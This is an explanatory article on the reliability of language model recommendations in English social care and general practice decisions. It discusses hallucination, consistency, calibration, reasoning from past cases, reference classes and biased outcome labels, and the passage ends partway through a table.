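# Reliability of language model recommendations in professional decisions about individuals

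## What a language model recommendation is and where professionals meet one

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it receives. Social workers, general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors of Britain's National Health Service) and other professionals now use these models when deciding on a person's care, protection or treatment. A recommendation is any model output that points towards a decision about a person. This includes explicit advice, such as a suggested action or a diagnosis, and summaries slanted towards one outcome. It excludes risk scores, which older statistical models produce to rank people by their predicted chance of an outcome.

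Suppose an 83-year-old woman in England lives alone and has had a fall, and her daughter asks the council to pay for care at home. Under the Care Act 2014 and its regulations, the woman's needs are eligible if they meet three conditions. They must arise from a physical or mental impairment or illness. They must leave her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, which include washing, dressing and eating properly. This must also have a significant impact on her wellbeing. The council assesses her savings and income separately to decide who pays.

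A social worker assessing a woman's care needs starts with the case record, which holds the notes, assessments and letters the service keeps about her. A model may have written a summary of it. During the visit, they discuss her daily life while a phone records the conversation. A model then transcribes the recording and drafts an assessment with a paragraph under each outcome. The software may add a list of follow-up actions, such as a referral to an occupational therapist. Afterwards, the social worker may ask a chatbot what equipment would help on the stairs, or whether the facts meet the eligibility test. The social worker then decides, often with the approval of a manager who has never met the woman and works from the record. A model may have written the first draft of nearly every page they use to make the decision. A model may also draft the care plan and the letter that tells her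 the result.

Swindon Borough Council piloted a tool to support social workers in adult care. The Department of Health and Social Care reported in *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) that the council's average Care Act assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, and the write-up from four hours to 1.5. The department gave no figure for how complete or accurate the assessments were, and a conversation a third as long provides less material for the write-up.

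### How a model produces advice

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token it knows. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. For an input x, the probability of a reply made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore a product:

P(w₁…wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁…wₙ₋₁)

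Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then train it further to produce replies that people or automated graders rate highly.

No term in that product measures whether a sentence is true. True sentences often come out likely because the training text and the input both support them, but a false sentence can also come out likely if it is the kind of thing such documents usually contain. Assessments of older people who have fallen often mention a pendant alarm, so where the recording is muffled, "she wears a pendant alarm" is a plausible next sentence whether or not she owns one. It will have the same grammar and professional tone as the true sentences around it, so readers can't use fluency, which is how easily a text reads, to tell them apart. Engineers call the false sentences hallucinations. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, has reported that the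 medicines regulator warned practices about hallucinations specifically in transcribing and summarising.

Newer systems look things up and reason at length before they answer, and some products link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording it came from. These measures can make false sentences rarer and easier to catch, but the model still generates text by the same process. It computes a probability for each token, but that number reflects how likely the wording is more than how likely the claim is to be true, and the reader of an assessment seldom sees it.

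### Four uses

Most professionals first meet a language model when it transcribes or summarises a meeting. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. Sutton Council's staff procedure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), lists voice-to-text software for writing assessments first among its examples. GPs use "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note and the referral letter. Anyone with the recording can check a transcript word by word, but a summary needs a different check because it depends on somebody's choice of what matters. NHS England makes the same distinction in regulation. According to Pulse, it regards transcription software that also summarises as likely to count as a medical device.

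Other tools suggest follow-up actions. The government's press release on the Swindon pilot lists "identifying gaps in support" among the things AI can do for care staff. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes providers who already use models to write individual care plans. A care plan lists things to do for one person, so it is a clear example of a recommendation. The department tells providers that a member of staff must review each plan for accuracy, and acknowledges that evidence for "truly personalised care plans is currently limited".

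A professional may also put a question to a model. Staff at Peterborough's council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine around the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, it has answered more than 1,200 staff questions and saved about 15 minutes each time. North Yorkshire Council's AI Policy Buddy, one of the projects collected by the children's charity Coram, gives staff up-to-date policy information. Tools like these draw on a defined body of material, whereas a general chatbot draws on its training and web searches and will respond to "what should I do about this family?" as readily as "what does the policy say?" Professionals can also encounter AI without their employer buying a tool. Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers told Community Care, in *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns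 of bias*, that social workers would meet AI anyway "because they'll be Googling resources or questions".

AI can also be used to search children's case files, which hold notes, forms and scanned images in different formats, sometimes going back many years. *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency*, published by CYP Now, described a North Yorkshire proof of concept that used AI to find information in these files. A search of one child's file can miss or misread an entry. A search of other people's files for similar cases goes further, because the outcomes of those cases suggest an outcome for the present one.

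The wording of a summary can affect the result of an assessment, though suppliers tend to regard most of these uses as safe. techUK, their trade body, told the Department for Education in 2026 that summarising, transcription and record search are low-risk applications, which is reasonable as a description of the task. In her assessment, the 83-year-old tells the social worker that she washes herself every morning, that it takes the best part of an hour, and that her hip hurts until lunch. Two accurate summaries are possible. One reads "washes independently", and the other reads "washes without help, but takes nearly an hour and is in pain afterwards". The regulations treat a person as unable to achieve an outcome if she can manage it only with significant pain, or only by taking significantly longer than would normally be expected. Under the second summary, washing may therefore count as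 one of the two outcomes she needs, while a manager who reads the first has no reason to ask about it.

Neither version recommends anything. Order and emphasis can have the same effect, as can a phrase like "reports some discomfort" when the woman was blunt. Human note-takers also slant their summaries, but a social worker who writes up a visit has to go back over it in memory. One who edits a finished draft mostly checks the sentences in front of them, and can easily miss what was left out.

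### How many councils and doctors use them

Official information on how councils use AI is limited. The Department for Education acknowledged in March 2026, in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), that it had "limited information" on use in practice. In November it joined in issuing non-statutory guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a national survey published in July, asked authorities whether their children's services team uses AI for any work, which tools it uses, and whether staff have guidance. A council could answer yes to the first question if a few people use AI to transcribe meetings or if every social worker drafts assessments with a model.

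An earlier survey by the association, *State of the sector* (2025), ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the councils that replied, 95% were using or exploring AI, and of those, 44% were doing so in adults' care and 31% in children's. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warned against treating the results as representative. The survey's definition of AI also included sensors and predictive systems. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reported on a survey of 37 county and unitary authorities in early 2025. Of these, 85% were using AI, and 70% of the users had it in adult social care and 54% in children's services. These shares may be higher partly because all of these authorities run social care, while England's district councils do not.

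Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reported that 30% of 861 respondents used AI tools in their daily work in 2025, up from 21% of 713 a year earlier. Because readers of the trade site chose whether to respond, the poll is better evidence that use rose than of how many social workers use AI. In November 2026, Social Finance wrote in *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* that thousands of social workers and managers across the UK use AI tools every day.

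Adoption has been faster in general practice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, found that 14% were using AI scribes and 39% intended to start soon. In a 2026 survey reported by Barts Charity, about four in ten GPs were using them, in an average of 60% of their consultations. A further 23% had used one before, so more than a third of the GPs who had ever tried a scribe were no longer using one.

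GPs use other AI tools besides scribes. The Royal College of General Practitioners, in *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, and the Nuffield Trust, a health research body, drew on answers from 2,108 GPs in 2025. According to Clinical Services Journal's report of the same title, 28% used AI tools for work; 13% had tools from their practice and 11% had found their own. Another 2025 survey, described in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), found that 95% of GPs had no formal training in these tools. The surveys of GPs count doctors, mostly across the whole UK, so they do not show how many practices in England use AI. They also do not measure how often a model's output changed what a doctor did.

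### What reliability means

Reliability has three parts, and a model can do well on one while failing another. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. For a yes-or-no recommendation on eligibility, a tester might compare the model's answers with those of a panel of experienced assessors or with appeal results, though both can be wrong. A summary can fail by including something false or by leaving out something that mattered, and a tester who counts only false sentences will miss what "washes independently" leaves out.

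Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same record. Two runs can give different answers because the software picks tokens partly by chance. If a model recommends funding in a share p of its runs on one record, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a colleague who repeated the query would get the opposite advice about one time in three. High consistency alone is little evidence that a model's recommendations are good, since a model that answered "not eligible" for everybody would be perfectly consistent.

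The remaining part is stated confidence that matches accuracy. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the event happens, so among all the cases to which a calibrated model assigns 70%, the event happens in about 70%. Words such as "clearly" and "may" also express confidence, but less precisely. Calibration is a property of many cases together. If 60% of applicants in a district qualify, a model that assigned 60% to every applicant would be perfectly calibrated but would give the social worker no information specific to the woman with the bad hip.

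### Following and overruling advice

Reliability is a property of the model, whereas reliance is how the professional uses the model's advice, and it depends on both whether the advice was right and whether the professional followed it.

| | Professional follows the advice | Professional rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

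Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, leads to decisions in the lower left cell. Overruling the model more often helps only if the professional picks the right cases. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 applicants and is right in 80 cases. A social worker who follows all of it makes 80 correct decisions. One who overrules 20 recommendations at random will, on average, catch four errors but reject 16 correct answers, and so make 68 correct decisions. A manager who saw only how often each social worker overruled the model would think the second was more careful. Researchers who test ways of improving reliance therefore have to look at right and wrong advice separately. They can do so because they know the answers in advance, while a professional at work cannot see which row of the table a case is in.

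### Why decisions about individuals are different

When an online shop recommends the wrong book, it loses a sale and learns from the mistake by the next day. A tool that gets 95% of eligibility decisions right still leaves 50 of every 1,000 applicants with the wrong result, and each of them bears the full effect of the error, however accurate the tool is for others.

The council also learns of its mistakes late, if at all. If it refuses the woman care and she then struggles, it may hear about it from a hospital months later, or never. If it funds care she did not need, probably nothing will reveal the mistake. So the social worker gets little feedback on when to trust the tool, and the developer gets little to improve it with.

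The person a record describes is often best placed to notice a mistake in it, but they may have dementia, be a small child, or not know that a model wrote the notes. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 4,039 adults, along with patients' own accounts. Of those polled, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, and 23% when the subject was domestic abuse. Some people felt their trust had been breached when they learned afterwards that a scribe had been used. Consent was also the theme when 54 council staff met in August 2026. Their meeting was the first of the quarterly sessions described in *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) by the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE).

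GPs in the survey that Barts Charity reported said that AI scribes have trouble with accents and with people who speak English as a foreign language. These errors would be concentrated in the records of patients who may find it hardest to check a note written in English. If an error causes harm, the individual user or the practice is liable, according to *AI Scribes Spread Rapidly Across UK Primary Care*. Responsibility is less clear in social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and found that their views on who was responsible for oversight varied widely, as Eichler reported in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (2026).

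## When likeness to past cases supports a recommendation

In an invented case, a health visitor, a nurse who sees families with young children at home, refers a four-month-old boy to the council's children's services because she is worried about neglect. His mother uses heroin. For the past three weeks he has lived with his grandmother, who looks after him day and night. A social worker asks a language model what the council should do, and the reply includes the line "In similar cases, children have usually needed to come into care." That would sway most readers, but whether it should depends on what "similar" means, and the reply doesn't define it.

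Past cases can influence what the model writes in three ways. First, the model may have absorbed them in training, when it processed court judgments, textbooks, inquiry reports and news stories about children at risk. Training left no record of which cases shaped which sentence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data with legal precedent, since judges and models both apply patterns from past decisions to new ones. The comparison holds for how past cases influence new decisions, but a judge also cites the earlier case, so the losing side can look it up and argue that it was different.

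A council can instead connect the model to a database of its closed cases. Software finds the records most similar to the new referral and passes them to the model with the question. Or the social worker can paste two or three old cases into the prompt, the text the model receives, and ask for advice in light of them. Either way, she can read the same cases as the model, but the software selects them using a similarity measure, while a person selects them from memory.

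### How software measures likeness

To compare two notes, search software turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The simplest vectors count words. The result then runs from 0, for notes with no words in common, to 1, for notes with the same words in the same proportions. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors stops a long note from scoring highly just because it is long. Here are three short notes:

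- New referral: "Mother uses heroin. Baby lives with grandmother."
- Closed case A: "Mother uses heroin. Baby lives with mother."
- Closed case B: "Nan looks after infant. Parents inject opiates."

Counting the words mother, uses, heroin, baby, lives, with and grandmother gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the new referral and (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) for case A. The top of the fraction is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 7. The bottom is √7 × √9, or about 7.94, so the similarity is 0.88. Case B has no words in common with the referral, so it scores 0. The software therefore puts forward case A, in which the baby stayed with a mother using heroin, instead of case B, in which the grandmother stepped in.

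Current systems use embeddings, which are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a trained network computes from a passage. Embeddings place "nan" close to "grandmother", so case B would score well. But an embedding represents a whole note as one vector, and a single decisive fact may barely change it. A similar problem occurs when comparing notes by word counts. If two notes each contain 200 different words and share 199 of them, their similarity is 199/200, or 0.995, however important the differing word is. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering on a field such as "main carer" before ranking the records, provided somebody has already worked out that the main carer matters.

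People make the same mistake. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (Voskoglou and Salem, 2014) uses the term "distracting problems" for old problems that resemble a new one on the surface but not in the structure that determines the solution. In the research it reviews, these problems mislead novices more than experts, because novices represent a problem mostly by its surface features.

### From an old case to a new decision

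Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. It grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory at Yale in the early 1980s, and textbooks usually describe it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For the boy, the system might retrieve the case of a baby whose mother used heroin and who went to foster carers. It reuses that solution by proposing foster care. Somebody then revises the proposal. The boy's grandmother already cares for him, so the plan might become an assessment of her and some financial help. Once the outcome is clear, the service retains the case so that later searches can find it. It should also retain failures, with the reason for each, so that the system does not repeat them.

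Anyone who receives advice as finished prose can easily skip revising it. Revising is also hard to do from the file alone. Voskoglou and Salem point out that a stored case typically holds the problem and its solution or outcome, but leaves the expert's reasoning implicit. An old file may record "placed with foster carers" without mentioning that a grandmother had declined to take the child.

Retrieval can help people notice relevant precedents they would otherwise overlook. In an experiment by Gick and Holyoak that the same review describes, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Only 10% of people found it unaided, compared with 30% of those who had first read about a general who sends parts of his army down several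 roads to converge on a fortress. A hint to use the story raised this to 70%, so many people knew the right precedent but had not noticed that it applied. A tool that showed a busy social worker a good precedent could do what the hint did, though it would show a bad one just as prominently.

Language models can lose track of relevant features when a case has many of them. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on invented credit card applications with up to ten factors, such as an insufficient income or a stable job. One method put the old cases and the new one into a single prompt and asked for the outcome. The other assigned a model to each old case to identify the factors that case shared with the new one, then used a fixed rule to decide the outcome. Under that rule, an old case counts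 only if the new applicant has all of its factors, and a more detailed old case overrides a less detailed one with the opposite outcome. The method with the fixed rule did better only when the new application had many factors.

Child protection files involve many factors and are messier than scenarios written for an experiment, so the result is a reason to be cautious about pasting old files into a prompt, although newer models may handle more factors. An answer in the test counted as right if it matched what the rule would have given, whether or not the applicant went on to repay. The experiment therefore measured how closely a model follows precedent, not whether the precedent is worth following.

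### What makes an analogy hold

Reusing an old solution is an argument from analogy. It assumes that because two cases are alike in some respects, the second will have the same outcome as the first. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. But simply counting resemblances soon leads to errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that Mars might support simple life. The argument is weaker for Mars today than for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold works against life.

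In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that likeness to a known case supports a conclusion about a new one only if the shared features are causally related to the outcome in the known case and the new case is not known to lack anything essential to that relation. Her causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract it. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction, only a strong correlation. Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the test requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the outcome in the known case. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two cases.

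Heroin use in a baby's home often leads to the baby being taken into care because a parent who is intoxicated or absent may not feed or watch him. This reason depends on who looks after the baby. In case A it was the mother, and here it is the grandmother, so the cases differ in the respect that matters most, and a similarity of 0.88 doesn't make up for that. If the mother turns out to have a key and to take the boy home at weekends, the analogy partly holds.

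Courts have long decided new cases by their likeness to past ones. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The manufacturer's duty depended on the consumer having no chance to inspect the product, so this one difference defeated the analogy.

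John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can settle these questions, because each analogy depends on local facts. His doubt is a good reason to be cautious about automating Bartha's test, since only someone who knows about babies, heroin and this particular grandmother can tell which difference is critical.

More modestly, an analogy can also show that a possibility deserves investigation. Case A gives poor support for foster care, but it is a good reason to ask how often the mother sees the boy.

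### Which group the child belongs to

One old case is little more than an anecdote, so a careful adviser would want to know how often such cases end in care. Suppose the council's records show the following:

| Past neglect referrals | Number | Entered care | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Infant, with parental heroin use | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Grandmother has taken over care | 300 | 15 | 5% |

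The boy belongs to all three groups. A reference class is the group of past cases whose rate of outcomes we use to judge a new one, and the reference class problem is that the probability changes with the group. Many philosophers think this is a problem only for those who define probability as frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival definitions, including probability as a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of it. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine against Jonathan Fuller's proposal to treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. A doctor who does so still has to decide which considerations should determine that belief.

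A common rule is to use the narrowest class with good data. The narrowest here would be infants who have a parent using heroin and are now looked after by their grandmother. Suppose the council has had six such infants, and one entered care. That is 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 64%. The rates for the larger groups cannot narrow that range, since they would be possible whether none or all of the six had entered care.

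Knowledge of causes is more useful. The 40% class leaves out who looks after the baby, which is a good reason to set it aside. The 5% figure could be too low for this boy, because that class may consist mainly of school-age children whose parents were ill, and a grandmother who can manage a nine-year-old may struggle with an infant whose mother comes to the door at night. A social worker could reasonably start from 5% and raise it to account for the boy's age and his mother's drug use, though how far is a matter of judgement. The 8% figure is the least useful because it leaves out nearly everything known about him.

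A language model's output may show part of how it chose the reference class. A retrieval tool can list the records it used, but the list doesn't show which features of those cases mattered. The output will usually include a reference class if the user asks for one, and may include one unprompted if the model reasons at length. But the model generates that explanation the same way it generates the advice, so the explanation can cite a sensible-sounding class that had no influence on the advice. If the cases were part of the model's training data, there may be no definite class to report. Unless the tool has access to counts like those in the table, a percentage in its reply is not a measured rate. A better check is to delete the sentence about the grandmother and run the query again several times. If the advice stays the same, her presence probably had little effect on it.

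### Evidence about him and evidence about others

Even if everyone agreed that the 40% class was the right one to use, many people would object to treating what happened in other families as grounds for removing a child. Legal philosophers have argued about this objection for decades, mostly using examples about traffic.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Mrs Smith crashes at night while avoiding a weaving taxi whose colour she could not see. Six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 0.6. A civil court requires only a probability above 0.5, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Thomson suspects this is because the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the disputed fact. Testimony from a witness who saw a red cab would have that connection,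 because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would evidence that Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening, because the party would explain the accident. Statistical evidence can have it too. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that gap and the rejection of a particular applicant.

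Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two kinds of evidence that a bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company: a witness who is about 70% reliable, and the company's 70% share of local buses. Courts accept the witness but usually not the market share. The proposed explanation is that only the witness's evidence supports a sensitive belief, meaning one the person would most probably not have held had it been false. Had the bus belonged to another firm, the witness would probably have said so, while the market share would have been the same. Another account is that a witness's mistake would need an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, whereas nothing would need explaining if the bus turned out to be one of the other 30%. Psychologists have also found unease about statistical evidence in experiments, as Ross notes.

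A model's advice can be insensitive in the same way. If it depends only on the rate for infants whose parents use heroin, it will be the same whether this baby is thriving or starving. The health visitor's weight chart does depend on his condition, because the line would probably have dropped if nobody had been feeding him properly.

Philosophers disagree about how much this should matter. Enoch and colleagues doubt that sensitivity should matter to the law for its own sake, and argue from incentives instead. People have less reason to behave well if a court will decide their case on figures about a group, whatever they do themselves. A mother considering drug treatment could likewise have less reason to seek it if it would not change the council's forecast. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which Enoch later co-wrote, returns to the doubt about sensitivity. Courts are not consistent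 either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they accept purely statistical evidence in cases about harm from toxic substances. *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) would admit a frequency if it tracks a stable causal disposition of the person or organisation in question.

Unlike the traffic cases, where the crash has already happened, child protection requires a social worker to judge what will happen to the boy. In England, a court can make a care order only if a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, and nobody can witness future harm. Even the weight loss on the chart is a warning only because other babies who lost weight came to harm. The objection therefore cannot rule out statistics about other people, but it does support looking for facts about this child and letting them change the answer.

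### How professionals compare with simple rules

Professionals who distrust statistics also reason from past cases. A doctor who remembers an earlier patient with the same symptoms is doing case-based reasoning, but only with cases from their own career, and striking cases are easier to remember than ordinary ones. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing such judgement with statistical formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, reports that about 20 studies existed by then and that the formula had equalled or beaten the clinicians in every one. It also reviews 136 studies on a wide range of outcomes and finds the formula almost always equal or better.

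Formulas tend to be moderately more accurate than clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found them about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two were roughly level or the clinicians did better.

The formulas can be simple. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even models with unoptimised weights, such as equal weights for every factor, predict better than clinical intuition. This is partly because a formula gives each factor the same weight every time, whereas a social worker may give heroin use more weight in the week after a child on her caseload has died.

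Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because it contains no term for broken legs. The boy's grandmother could be a similar exception if she changes his prospects and the formula leaves her out. But professionals tend to see too many exceptions. In a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians were free to override a formula, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. A broken leg is easy to verify and all but rules out the cinema. An impression that the mother "seemed sincere" is neither easy to verify nor close to decisive, and three weeks of good care by a grandmother falls somewhere in between.

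These studies undermine the idea that an unaided professional is the safe alternative, but they are not evidence for language models. The formulas weighed defined inputs the same way each time, and researchers checked their predictions against outcomes. A language model may give different advice when run again on the same case, and a council that buys one may have no such check on its advice for the decisions the council faces. The model's advantage over Meehl's formulas is that it reads free text and so can pick up the grandmother, though only testing can establish whether it gives her the right weight.

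### When likeness is enough

Likeness to past cases justifies a recommendation about the boy when the shared features are relevant to the outcome and a proper search has found no difference between his case and the others that breaks that connection. The search has to go beyond the file, so someone must ask the grandmother whether she means to keep him and whether his mother has a key.

If the recommendation relies on a rate, the adviser should name the class of past cases it comes from, give the size of that class and try other reasonable classes. When they all support the same recommendation, the choice between them hardly matters. Here the rates range from 5% to 40%, so the adviser has to explain why the chosen class suits this family. The outcomes must also be a good guide to future decisions, and a child's entry into care shows only what a council did, not whether it was right.

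A good track record can partly make up for a missing explanation. If a model had advised well on thousands of similar referrals, a social worker would have reason to listen to it even if nobody could trace the cases behind its advice. But "similar referrals" is another reference class, and a model that is right about 90% of neglect referrals could be right much less often about infants living with grandparents. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their witness, whose 70% reliability is also a frequency.

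The more drastic the council's plan, the stronger the evidence should be that past cases resemble this one. A visit to the grandmother this week would do little harm, so a single similar case that ended badly is reason enough for one. Taking the boy away from her would require a relevant and defensible comparison, along with evidence that would have looked different had he been safe. The model's mention of "similar cases", without any cases attached, is a reason to visit but not to remove him.

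## What the outcomes of past cases can and cannot teach

Even when two cases are alike, the outcome of the earlier one can be a poor guide to the later one. A council's file may show that an older man received four hours of home care a week. When another man with the same difficulties applies, a language model that has retrieved the file may suggest four hours for him too. But the file doesn't show whether four hours was enough. The council may not have had the budget for more, or the first man's wife may have provided the rest of his care.

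### Records of what a service did

The four hours are a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of an unrecorded one, here the man's need for care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known case of a misleading proxy in American health care. Health systems used a risk score to pick patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, but the developers had trained the score to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

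The score predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The developers had already left race out of the inputs, but that could not solve the problem. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

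*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that this score would have passed an ordinary validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. More data would not necessarily have helped either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra information does not always improve a prediction when the recorded outcome is biased, contrary to what many developers assume. If people who live far from a hospital use it less, for example, adding distance to the inputs makes a cost prediction more accurate but may make the score worse at finding sick people in remote places.

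Changing the outcome worked better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then tried a score that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. But somebody has to suspect a proxy before they can replace it, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation explain who chose the outcome labels and how, and flag proxies such as cost.

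Proxies in child protection include entry into care and re-referral. A re-referral means that somebody has reported the family again, so it depends on who is watching as well as on what happens at home.

### Outcomes that include the effect of help

Suppose that re-referral were a perfect measure of harm. It would still mislead if the council had helped some families and not others. In this invented example, a council gave support to every family it considered high-risk and to nobody else:

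| Families | Number | Support | Re-referrals | Re-referrals had there been no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | All | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Other | 800 | None | 120 (15%) | 120 (15%) |

A model that learns from the recorded re-referrals will rank the high-risk families as safer than the others, with a 10% chance of re-referral against 15%. This forecast is correct under the council's existing policy. But a social worker who uses the forecast to decide who needs support will take support away from the families it was protecting. If all 200 lost support, the council should expect 60 more re-referrals.

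The same thing can happen with a handful of retrieved files. If a language model finds five old cases like the new one and none of those families came back, it may write that families in this position have generally done well. That would be true, but a reader could easily take it as a reason to close the case without asking what help those five families had.

Let X be what the council knows about a family, T be 1 if the family got support and 0 if not, and Y be 1 if the family was re-referred and 0 if not. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of re-referral given the council's past practice in giving support. The social worker needs P(Y(0) = 1 | X), where Y(0) is the outcome the family would have had without support (T = 0). For the high-risk families, the first probability is 0.10 and the second is 0.40.

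One remedy is to train the model only on families that got no support, which requires a record of who received what. This gives the right answer if two main conditions hold. The record must contain everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome, and some families of every kind must have gone without help. The example fails the second condition because every high-risk family got support. A model trained on the other 800 families would have to extrapolate to high-risk families, and might well predict about 15% for them. The table includes the 40% figure only because the example is invented.

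Suppose the support team had been full for a few months, so that 40 of the 200 high-risk families got no support, and 16 of those 40 came back. The council could then estimate that 40% of high-risk families come back without support, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 57%. That estimate would be too low if the team had given its last places to the families it was most worried about.

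Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, tested the remedy on more than 30,000 calls to a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that the county had not investigated, both to predict re-referral within six months. The county investigated about half of its calls. If the models had selected the same share for investigation, the first would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which the county later placed the child away from home, and the second about 27%.

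A standard test against recorded outcomes nevertheless favoured the first model. When the second model rated a family as high-risk and the county's help then prevented a re-referral, the test counted the rating as a false alarm. The comparison using placements is more informative, but the county also decides on placements, so this comparison partly measures agreement with the county's own staff. No test can confirm that the records held everything that influenced the decision to investigate, although they held over 1,000 pieces of information per call.

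### Whether language models notice the problem

An analyst at a council might now ask a language model to build a predictor like these. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether the resulting code would account for the effect of past help. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked each model to write a program. The child welfare task was to model re-referral to "inform future screening decisions". The health task was to predict patients' costs, and the jobs task was to predict the earnings of jobseekers, some of whom had been through a training programme.

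Each model answered every version of each task 30 times, for 9,240 responses in all. There were seven versions of the prompt. One had no hint, and three described in ordinary language how help might affect outcomes, with increasing detail about what to predict. The other three gave the target and the main assumption in mathematical notation, the method, or all of these together. A response passed if its code used an accepted way of estimating the outcome without help, such as training only on people who got none. The table shows the share that passed under three of the versions:

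| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
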